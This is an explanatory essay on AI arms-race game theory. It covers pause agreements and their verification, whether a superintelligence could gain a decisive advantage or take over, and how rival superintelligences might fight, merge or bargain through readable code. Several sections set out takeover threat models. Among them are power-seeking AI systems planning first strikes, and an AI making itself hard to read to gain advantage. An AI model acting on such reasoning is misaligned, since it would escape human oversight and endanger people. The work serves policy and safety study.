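Gan says he has no evidence to guide his values for survival and strategic control, so month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast. He also treats a breakout as decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader. In his simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the leader. But even if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, it is still the first to reach AI better than the best human experts, in month 39.6. The breakout therefore matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to attack.

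The countries in the game also believe the danger is lower than it is in the scenario. If they saw an 80 per cent risk from racing, the leader would at first rather let the follower break out than restart. Its threat to restart would become believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race less deadly, and the agreement would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If unrestrained development carried a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the threat would be believable at once, but the countries would gain so little from pausing that the agreement would last about three days. So a greater danger makes restraint more valuable, but it can make the threat behind the agreement harder to believe.

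### Why equals find it harder

Between countries at the same level, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead immediately, so the time it takes to overtake can't serve as the measure. What matters is how long a lead has to be before it is decisive. If a decisive lead takes Δ months of full-speed work at the start of the pause, a breakout that begins d months later takes

12 × log₂(1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)) months.

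If a 12-month lead is decisive (Δ = 12), a breakout takes seven months after a one-year pause and 3.9 months after a two-year pause. The agreement holds until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement can't start, because six months is already shorter than the critical window.

A follower with as many chips as the leader is also harder to deter. It relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes, so it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

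China is about seven months behind the United States, so the two resemble Gan's leader and follower more than his equal rivals. But Gan's follower does its own research at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace. China's pace would be about 25 per cent of America's if, as Gan assumes, research pace rises with the square root of computing power, since 80,000 Hours estimates that China has roughly one-sixteenth of America's computing power. In the closest case Gan calculates, 27 per cent, the agreement lasts only until month 8.

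### Plan A and its five-year pause

Gan offers his model as a test for Plan A, a proposal from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the research group he leads, the AI Futures Project. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030. They stop frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers train AI only in audited clusters and share their research openly. Semafor reports that supporters of faster development reject the fear of extinction behind the plan.

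In Gan's main example, cooperation fails less than a third of the way through a five-year pause. It could last longer if the agreement also required both countries to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check this. Cooperation would then be safer and worth more, and would last until month 25.5, which is still less than halfway through the pause. Gan doesn't conclude that Plan A would fail, since cheaper monitoring and faster responses could extend cooperation further.

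Plan A also restricts the secret use of computing power. In Gan's model, a breakout can draw on the country's growing stock of chips, which is why later breakouts are faster. If every new chip went into an audited data centre, the hidden stock would stop growing, and so would the advantage of a later breakout. Similarly, a defender of the plan argues in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* that it lets computing power grow while tightly limiting progress in algorithms because new algorithms can spread to secret projects and chips can't. The newest computers would also be where the other country could reach them, so a government that openly broke the agreement might lose them.

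All this depends on finding the chips that already exist. The same discussion cites a median estimate that a secret project might have computing power equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 AI chips, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find it.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a stricter agreement that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until developers know how to control it. Their draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

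- Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. DeepSeek's January 2025 model, R1, took about four times as many.
- Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Secret training within this limit would be slow. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The hidden project in the Plan A estimate could in principle reach that total in 11 minutes, so a few undetected warehouses of chips could matter more than thousands of small violations.

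Limits on chips would weaken as algorithms improved. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, then after five years a legal training run would achieve what takes 32 times as much computing power today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would look for banned research through interviews, whistleblowers and other methods, but a few people working on a new idea are much harder to find than a data centre.

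The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. Scher and colleagues expect a treaty between these two alone to last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up with the current frontier. Members would press countries that stayed out with export controls and sanctions, and disrupt their projects if necessary. Disrupting projects would carry the same risks of war and mistaken attacks as other sabotage.

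They admit that the treaty would end America's lead, leak sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They also see no political will for it yet. They accept the treaty's drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. A government that rates the danger much lower, or fears its rival more, would have little reason to sign.

### What inspectors would learn

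In a 2020 article, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman explained why arms control is rare even though rivals could often gain from it. A state has to reveal enough for its rival to check compliance, but the same information may help the rival attack.

Suppose each state would be 1 point better off if both held back than if both raced, and would lose 20 points if attacked. A state should then refuse inspections that raise its chance of being attacked by more than five percentage points. If giving inspectors a 40 per cent chance of catching a cheat requires access that raises the risk by more than that, no agreement is possible, even though both states would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

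Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. If each country also lost 0.5 in security from inspections, a third of what it gains from pausing, the agreement in his main example would fail before the sixth month instead of in month 18.9.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces. But to tell military AI from civilian AI, they might need to see algorithms, training data and how the armed forces use them.

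Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI easier to recognise, perhaps by requiring separate hardware or digital markers for AI in weapons. They point out that American and Soviet long-range missiles were once deployed much like space rockets, but became easy to distinguish from them after planners put the missiles in underground silos. Making military AI recognisable might help with drones, but it would do little to control the development of a superintelligence, because a civilian laboratory could build one without making anything that looked like a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that neither power will get far enough ahead to transform the international order, so they leave out the case that most worries supporters of a pause.

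Harack (2025) is more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, which describes workable ways to verify some agreements. But he expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. An agreement about large data centres may therefore be easier to check than one about what a drone is allowed to do.

Inspectors may also be able to check a data centre without seeing all its secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on the network cables record what the chips do. The operator commits to its records in advance, and computers with no outside connection check a random sample. If 1 per cent of the records were false, a sample of 51 would have a 40 per cent chance of including a false one. This method covers only data centres that inspectors know about, and both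 countries would have to trust the equipment.

### The steps taken in 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less than these models require. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Dario Amodei's rule, from September 2026, is that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Gan's model allows a little more, since a leader six months ahead could stop for a year before losing its place. But the leader would have used up its whole lead by then, and an agreement would let it wait longer.

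On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much by racing as it did before. The audits may still make individual systems safer. But all six companies are American, so the accord gives the US government no assurance about Chinese laboratories.

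The American and Chinese governments had announced a dialogue on AI a few days earlier. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which promise talks on risks and benefits and a channel to communicate about incidents. Washington called the subject "super intelligence" while Beijing called it AI, but President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the talks are about systems far beyond human ability. The next exchange was due by November.

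Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Reports of the summit do not mention a formal session of the dialogue.

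These steps could help a little in a trust game. Shared testing methods might bring the two governments' views of the danger closer together, which matters because a government that sees little danger can draw a more worried one into a race. The incident channel might keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. As Bessent describes it, the military understanding goes beyond the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, but like that statement, it includes no way to check compliance.

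None of the steps would solve a prisoner's dilemma, because the two governments have agreed to no limits on AI development and no inspections or penalties. The incident channel also depends on each country reporting its own incidents, and while a government might report an accident, it would be very unlikely to report its own breakout.

Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the summit. In Gan's model, such controls could make an agreement easier or harder to keep. If they slow the follower's own research by a quarter, the follower needs 13.5 months to catch up instead of 12, which gives inspectors more time. But if they also raise the leader's expected share of control after a race from 50 to 55 per cent, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from cheating. That change alone would make the agreement end in month 10.8 instead of month 18.9.

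## Could several superintelligences coexist, or would one prevail?

If rivals can't agree to hold back, one may build a superintelligence and others may follow within months. Whether the others stay independent depends on what the first can do to them before they catch up.

### Bostrom's case for a single winner

The debate goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Katja Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom asked whether one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-maker able to solve all the world's major coordination problems. In the historical races he looked at, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. He thought a lead like that could be decisive if AI improved fast enough.

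The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein quote one of his examples in their draft *The Polarity Problem*. A project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point at which the AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to finish. If the runner-up is six months behind, the leader finishes in month 12 and the runner-up reaches the crossover in month 15. If the runner-up is only two months behind, it reaches the crossover in month 11, before the leader has finished. So the leader finishes before the runner-up reaches the crossover only if its lead is longer than three months.

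An actor with such an advantage may not use it. The United States did not try to conquer the world while it alone had atomic bombs. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be more likely than a human group to use its advantage, partly because people are more reluctant to gamble everything they have.

### How much is a few months worth?

Suppose two projects have the same resources and follow the same path, one some months after the other. The lag in months stays constant, but the leader's advantage grows as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every T months, a leader L months ahead is 2^(L/T) times as capable:

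| Capability doubles every | Leader is 7 months ahead | Leader is 2 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 5 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 month | 128 times | 4 times |

Capability has no agreed unit, so the multiples are only illustrative. According to Epoch AI, China lags by an average of seven months. A rival might need two months to steal a new method and put it to use. Copying therefore keeps rivals close, but less so if AI speeds up research without speeding up theft.

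Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on Plan A, made a similar argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If AI makes progress 10 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years. At 100 times, a lead of about four months would be enough. By his rule, a seven-month lead is decisive if progress is at least 51 times as fast. He put the chance that one project would become able to take over at 30 per cent or more.

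The rule fits the age of battleships better than the nuclear age, because a nuclear power whose technology was 30 years out of date could still destroy its enemy's cities.

Kokotajlo also explains how a project could pull ahead without outpacing everyone else combined. Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a month, each of nine rivals makes 10, and all of them publish half of their discoveries. Everyone can use what the others publish, so the leader gains one discovery a month on each rival, although it makes only 12 of the world's 102. If the nine rivals shared their secrets with each other, they would quickly overtake the leader. Kokotajlo thinks such a coalition would be hard to run, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

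Secrets also leak, and Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home. But the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. A spy who copied a finished superintelligence could close the gap at once, if the spy's country had enough chips to run it.

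Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued the opposite in a contribution to Grace's summary. He said new technologies usually spread because their owners gain by selling them and because a small group does less research than the rest of the world. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. One reader objected that the team would only have to overpower the world's armies. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold increase in productivity would leave it smaller than those armies.

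The jump could be much smaller for a project the size of a national industry. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion. A project with that much money would need only a 35-fold increase to reach the same level as Christiano's 10,000-fold one. His argument is therefore stronger against a start-up taking over the world than against a superpower doing so.

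### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce the problem to three lengths of time: how long an attack takes to prepare (A), how long a defence takes (D), and how far behind the trailing side is (L). Their players are AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the same calculation applies to states that use such systems.

The leader's attack is ready after A months and the laggard's defence after L + D months, so the leader can win if A < L + D. The laggard's attack is ready after L + A months and the leader's defence after D months, so the laggard can win only if L + A < D.

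Suppose an attack takes six months to develop and a defence takes 12. A laggard three months behind can strike in month 9, before the leader's defence is ready. A laggard eight months behind can't strike until month 14, after the leader's defence is ready. But in both cases the leader can strike in month 6, long before the laggard has a defence. The closer laggard therefore wins only if the leader doesn't attack first.

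If the two times are swapped, the result changes for the closer laggard but not for the more distant one:

| Time to attack | Time to defend | Laggard 3 months behind | Laggard 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | Either side can win | Only the leader can win |
| 12 months | 6 months | Neither side can win | Only the leader can win |

In general, only the leader can win if its lead is longer than the difference between attack time and defence time. If the lead is shorter, the outcome depends on whether attack or defence is faster, and the two sides can safely coexist only if defence is faster.

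Cybersecurity research suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but that defenders may gain it as investment grows. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attack works if the attacker finds one that the defender has missed. If each side has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, the attack works 61 per cent of the time. The success rate rises to 94 per cent if each side finds half the flaws, but falls to 9 per cent if each finds 99 per cent of them. Superintelligences might search thoroughly enough for defence to win, but the laggard would still need time to search.

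In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the lag averages 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence three, and the leader has a 0.3 per cent chance of being able to win. That figure assumes that the time needed to attack is known to within a few days. If its standard deviation is 15 days instead of three, the chance rises to 22 per cent. Nobody could estimate even that precisely how long an unbuilt superintelligence would need to attack.

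Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with Bostrom about the speed of self-improvement. They conclude that its pattern has no effect on who wins, because both sides need the same time to become able to attack or defend at all, and that time cancels out. This holds only if a finished defence stops every later attack, however capable the attacker has become. Bostrom's view seems more realistic, since a defence that works against an equal might fail against an opponent many times as capable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that speed could matter if the chance of success depended on relative capability.

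### What the lead-time model implies for first strikes

Even a leader that wants peace may have reason to attack. Suppose it values coexistence at 100, victory at 90 and defeat at 0. In the example where attack takes six months and defence 12, a leader with a laggard three months behind can't finish a defence in time, so it should attack if it thinks the laggard is more than 10 per cent likely to attack. If the laggard is eight months behind, the leader can rely on its defence and has no need to attack. A longer lead therefore makes it easier for a leader that wants peace to keep it, but a leader that prefers victory to coexistence would attack in both cases.

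The laggard can't win by hurrying its own attack unless it overtakes the leader. It does better to use the weapons it already has before the leader's system is ready, so the model provides another reason for preventive attacks and sabotage.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack unless failure would leave it much worse off. If victory is worth 100, leaving the rival alone 50 and a failed attack 40, the leader should attack when its chance of success is above 17 per cent. If a failed attack is instead worth −1,000, it should attack only when that chance is above 95 per cent.

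More rivals also discourage attack, because a leader has to defeat all of them to dominate. A leader with an independent 80 per cent chance of defeating each of five rivals would defeat all five only 33 per cent of the time. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that more projects would make it harder to prevent dangerous AI from being built.

They would also like each system to be unsure whether it is the leader, since a laggard that chooses to attack may be left undefended against the leader's earlier strike. This contrasts with Sarah Kreps's case for openness, and it rests on their assumption that the systems can't bargain. It also works only if a defence could be ready in time. If an attack takes six months to prepare, a defence takes 12 and the laggard is three months behind, neither side could finish a defence before the other attacked, so uncertainty gives neither a reason to build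 one.

### Would nuclear weapons keep the laggard independent?

In the lead-time model, both sides start undefended. But a state whose nuclear forces would survive any attack has in effect finished its defence before the race begins, so no lead is long enough to defeat it.

Patell and Guest note that a decisive advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which would take a series of demanding technical achievements. If the laggard had 200 launchers and an attack had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying them all would be only 13 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.995 per cent chance against each.

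But the attacker might not have to destroy every launcher. A missile defence could stop the missiles from a few surviving launchers, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that autonomous weapons might disable command and control very quickly. Surviving launchers might then never receive an order to fire.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". The paper also quotes *Superintelligence Strategy*, which compares the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

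Readers of Grace's summary argued over that comparison. Forces of a few hundred Spaniards conquered empires of millions in Mexico and Peru, but disease and large numbers of local allies helped them. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. That is a fair point, but the Aztecs had no weapon that could destroy Spanish cities. The comparison therefore holds only if superintelligence can overcome nuclear deterrence, which is what the two sides dispute.

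### How fast rivals caught up in 2025 and 2026

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), the index found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. But Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

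Even a lag in months depends on how researchers measure it. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that new models come out at intervals, so a trailing model's score usually falls between those of two earlier frontier models. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored about 139 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 137 the previous September, and o1 had scored 143 in December. R1's lag was therefore about one month measured against o1, four months against o1-mini, and three months against a straight line drawn between the two.

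The same problem affects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimate that open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, up from three months in an October 2025 estimate. The average gap in score was eight points. But Epoch AI finds that the frontier score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace it would take about seven months to gain eight points.

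These estimates show rivals following a few months behind the leader. That is good evidence that several powers would compete while AI improves at its present pace and companies release their best models. It is weaker evidence about a period of rapid self-improvement, when the same lag would mean a larger gap in capability and, as Kokotajlo expects, the leading companies might "go quiet" and keep their discoveries to themselves.

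### Three outcomes and the position of middle powers

Amadori and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, predict what states will do if AI progress is rapid and nothing stops them from building dangerous systems. They assume that access to AI overwhelmingly determines power. Once AI does most AI research, the best system also produces the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only grow. They expect the superpowers to race with heavy state support, and the race to end in one of three ways:

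- One state gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.
- People lose control of powerful AI, which leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.
- A laggard attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a war between major powers.

A preventive war is most likely if AI research is predictable or easy to observe.

In this model, middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but little chance of winning the race, can't by themselves force the superpowers to stop. They will also lose diplomatic leverage as companies in the superpowers automate more of the economy. One option is to ally with a superpower, which Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the superpower wins the race, keeps control of its AI and avoids a ruinous war. If the chances of these were 50, 70 and 80 per cent, the wager would succeed 28 per cent of the time.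 Even after a win, the ally could do nothing if the superpower violated its sovereignty.

The model's three outcomes do not include lasting coexistence, mainly because the model assumes that the leader's advantage keeps growing until it is decisive. If both sides have equal resources, the gap in capability may widen, but the laggard still reaches each level the same number of months after the leader. Both sides could survive if defence is easier than attack or if nuclear deterrence holds. A middle power with its own secure nuclear weapons would also have more options than the model allows.

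Amadori and colleagues are less confident about what happens if AI stops improving before it can automate AI research. They think weaker systems might still undermine nuclear deterrence, concentrate power in a few hands or manipulate the public, and they consider democracies especially vulnerable to manipulation.

### Where a 58 per cent chance of catastrophe comes from

A forecast posted on the forum LessWrong gives a 17 per cent chance that one nation will dominate, a 25 per cent chance that none will, and a 58 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or disempowered. These figures come from three guesses:

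- The leading project has a two-thirds chance of trying to dominate and a one-third chance of aiming for a multipolar outcome.
- An attempt to dominate avoids catastrophe one time in four.
- An attempt at a multipolar outcome avoids it three times in four.

Two-thirds of one-quarter is 17 per cent, one-third of three-quarters is 25 per cent, and the remaining 58 per cent is catastrophe. Changing one guess at a time gives quite different results:

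| Change | One nation dominates | No nation dominates | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| Attempts to dominate avoid catastrophe half the time | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Attempts at a multipolar outcome avoid it half the time | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| The leader is equally likely to try either | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

The forecaster gives reasons for the guesses, such as that a secret project would cut corners, but no data. The forecaster also assumes that an attempt to dominate ends in either success or catastrophe. If half of the attempts that avoided catastrophe failed and left several powers in place, the first two figures would become 8 and 33 per cent.

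The categories are also not based on how many superintelligences there will be. The forecaster counts an AI takeover as a catastrophe, even if a single AI ends up in charge, and the multipolar outcomes include one in which the nuclear powers jointly build a single superintelligence that serves all their governments. The 25 per cent is therefore not the chance that several superintelligences coexist.

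The forecast also requires coexistence to last until at least the end of the century. One reader of Grace's summary argued that a single AI could still take control long after the first ones appeared. If the chance of this were 2 per cent a year, coexistence would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years.

### Would several be safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that humanity would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. A single superintelligence would then probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large population would. With ten systems, the chance that at least one shares our values is 65 per cent if their chances are independent. But if developers copy each other's methods, the systems may all be safe or all be unsafe, and the chance could be close to 10 per cent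 again. The copying that prevents any one project from pulling ahead could therefore also remove much of the benefit of having several systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that several superintelligences could be worse for humanity than one if they fought each other persistently.

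## Would rival superintelligences fight or strike bargains?

Suppose Blue and Red each have a superintelligence, and neither system can destroy the other without heavy losses. A war would waste resources that both could use, so there should be a deal that both prefer to fighting, as in Fearon's theory of war between states. Optimists think superintelligences would find and keep such deals far more reliably than governments do. Pessimists reply that anything that makes an AI's promises believable would also make its threats believable.

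### Why they might settle

Systems that forecast well should disagree less than governments do about who would win a war. If both systems estimated that Blue's AI had an 80 per cent chance of winning, they could avoid fighting by drawing lots at those odds or by dividing everything 80 to 20.

As with states, the loser of the lottery could still fight. If Blue's AI planned to attack whenever it lost the draw, its overall chance of winning would be 96 per cent (80 per cent from the draw, plus 80 per cent of the remaining 20). Red's AI would foresee this and refuse to draw. The lottery works only if each side can prove beforehand that it will accept the result. No human leader can prove that, but an AI is a computer program, and its rival could in principle read the code.

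### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyzes games in which each player writes a program to choose on its behalf, and each program can read the other before choosing. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit a program that holds back if the other program is identical to it and races otherwise.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each player gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Two identical programs hold back, so each player gets 3. A player that submits anything else faces a program that races, so it gets at most 2. The players can therefore cooperate even if they meet only once, even though the only equilibrium of the ordinary one-shot game is for both to race. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

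Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that racing together also remains an equilibrium. If Red's program always races, Blue can do no better than to race too. Readable code thus makes the prisoner's dilemma more like a trust game.

Readable code can enforce very unequal deals too. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others tried to minimise its payoff, which is 2 in this game. For example, Blue's program could always hold back while Red's races 40 per cent of the time. Blue would get 2.2 on average and Red 3.4, and neither would gain by changing its program. The players still have to choose which of the possible deals their programs will enforce.

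### From identical code to proof

Exact matching, in which a program cooperates only with identical copies of itself, is a poor basis for peace between rivals, because American and Chinese laboratories would certainly not produce identical superintelligences. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that even an irrelevant change to one copy, such as an added comment, makes the original defect against it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a world of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques.

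Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that respond to what an opponent will do, however its code is written. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the opponent's code, that the opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem breaks the circle. It says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument has four steps:

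1. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If a proof of S exists, each FairBot will find that the other cooperates, and will cooperate too. So if S is provable, it is true.
3. The formal system can establish step 2 from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S. Both programs find the proof they need, and both cooperate.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. As long as the logic FairBot uses proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

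FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 4 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and designed PrudentBot to fix it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots but exploits any program that cooperates unconditionally, so people who simply trusted such a system would get nothing in return.

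FairBot as described might search for a proof forever. Later versions stop at a maximum proof length, and two copies still cooperate if that limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists how high the limit must be as an open problem.

Levine also describes programs that run each other's code instead of proving things about it. To avoid simulating each other endlessly, each program cooperates outright some of the time, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs always cooperate, because every chain of simulations eventually ends in cooperation. A player whose program always races gets only 2.1 on average, but would get 3 by submitting the same kind of program as its opponent.

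### Merging instead of trading

Two rival AIs could also merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to companies, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. The AIs could build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their goals, then hand over everything they own to it. If Blue's AI were stronger, it could demand a larger weight. Each would need to check the new system only while they were building it, which Dai thought much easier than checking what code an existing AI is really running. He suggested that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single decision-maker.

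A few weeks later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described a problem with merging. One AI wants at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples. Neither values anything short of its target. A merged AI that weighted the two goals equally would put all its effort into whichever was slightly easier. If paperclips had a 95 per cent chance of success and staples 94 per cent, it would make only paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge.

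They could get round this by flipping a coin first and building an AI with the winner's goal. Each would then have about a 47 per cent chance. If one were stronger, they could weight the coin in its favour.

Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe. The contents are worth 3 points, and trying a combination subtracts 2. Each AI is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. On its own, each would expect 2.7 points from its guess, more than the 2 it would lose by trying, so it would try. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance. It would expect only 1.35 points from either guess and try neither, so both AIs would rather stay separate.

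According to *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), when the parties have different beliefs, the merged AI should shift weight towards the goals of whichever party predicts better, rather than keep the weights fixed. Suppose two AIs start with equal weights, and one gives an event a 90 per cent chance while the other gives it 30 per cent. If the event happens, the weights become 75 and 25 per cent. Both can accept this rule because each expects its own predictions to be better.

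Merging still requires both sides to hand over everything. An AI that kept a secret data centre could let its rival disarm and then attack. Checking the new AI's code would not reveal the data centre.

### The race to commit first

In a game of chicken, if Blue's AI can prove that it will race whatever happens, Red's AI does best to yield. Red's AI can reason the same way, so each has an incentive to commit first.

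Daniel Kokotajlo described this as a commitment race in a 2019 post. The danger is that both AIs commit before seeing what the other has done. Suppose it takes an hour to detect a rival's commitment, and each AI commits at a random moment within a ten-hour period. They lock themselves into a clash 19 per cent of the time. If each tries to commit sooner and the period shrinks to two hours, the figure rises to 75 per cent. AIs that rush also commit before thinking through the consequences.

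Reading a rival's code helps only if an AI is willing to be influenced by what it reads. But an AI that yields to commitments it can see gives its rivals a reason to make them, so it might prefer not to look, or might rewrite itself to ignore all threats. Ignoring threats discourages them if everyone knows about the policy in time, but two AIs that ignore threats and also make them will still end up in conflict.

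Rival superintelligences may also disagree about what counts as a threat. Suppose two of them have 100 units of resources to divide, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Blue's AI demands 60 because it thinks shares should reflect power, while Red's AI demands 50 because it thinks shares should be equal. Each regards its own demand as fair and the other's as extortion. If both have committed to their demands, they can't agree, even though each would rather accept the other's terms than get nothing.

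Red's AI could reduce the damage with a less rigid policy, such as accepting a demand for 60 with a probability of just under five-sixths. Blue's AI would then expect slightly less than 50 from demanding 60, so it would gain nothing by asking for more than an equal share. If it asked anyway, the two would fail to agree about 17 per cent of the time instead of always, which is still a high risk if failure means war.

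### Hidden strength and unreadable code

Even very intelligent superintelligences may disagree about how a war between them would go, because each has the same reasons as a state to hide its cyber weapons. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to conflict between people and AIs of roughly human-level power. He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two have never fought a war. Both reasons would also apply to a first war between superintelligences. He adds that people and AIs may analyse information differently, and the same could be true of AIs with different training.

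How much disagreement a bargain can survive depends on how destructive the war would be. In Goldstein's model, war destroys a share of what the two sides are fighting over. If both sides are equally optimistic, the limits are:

| Share that war would destroy | No deal is possible if each side puts its chance of winning above |
|---|---|
| 5% | 53% |
| 20% | 62.5% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 50% or more | No level of optimism rules out a deal |

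A quick, precise war between computer systems might destroy very little, so even slight overconfidence could prevent a deal.

Readable code would make a rival's promises believable only if the rival really ran that code and the reader could tell what the code would do. Today's AI systems are hard to predict this way. Levine notes that even their engineers often can't follow how they think, except by reading the text they produce while reasoning. A superintelligence might understand another one better, but an AI that gained by being hard to read could make itself so.

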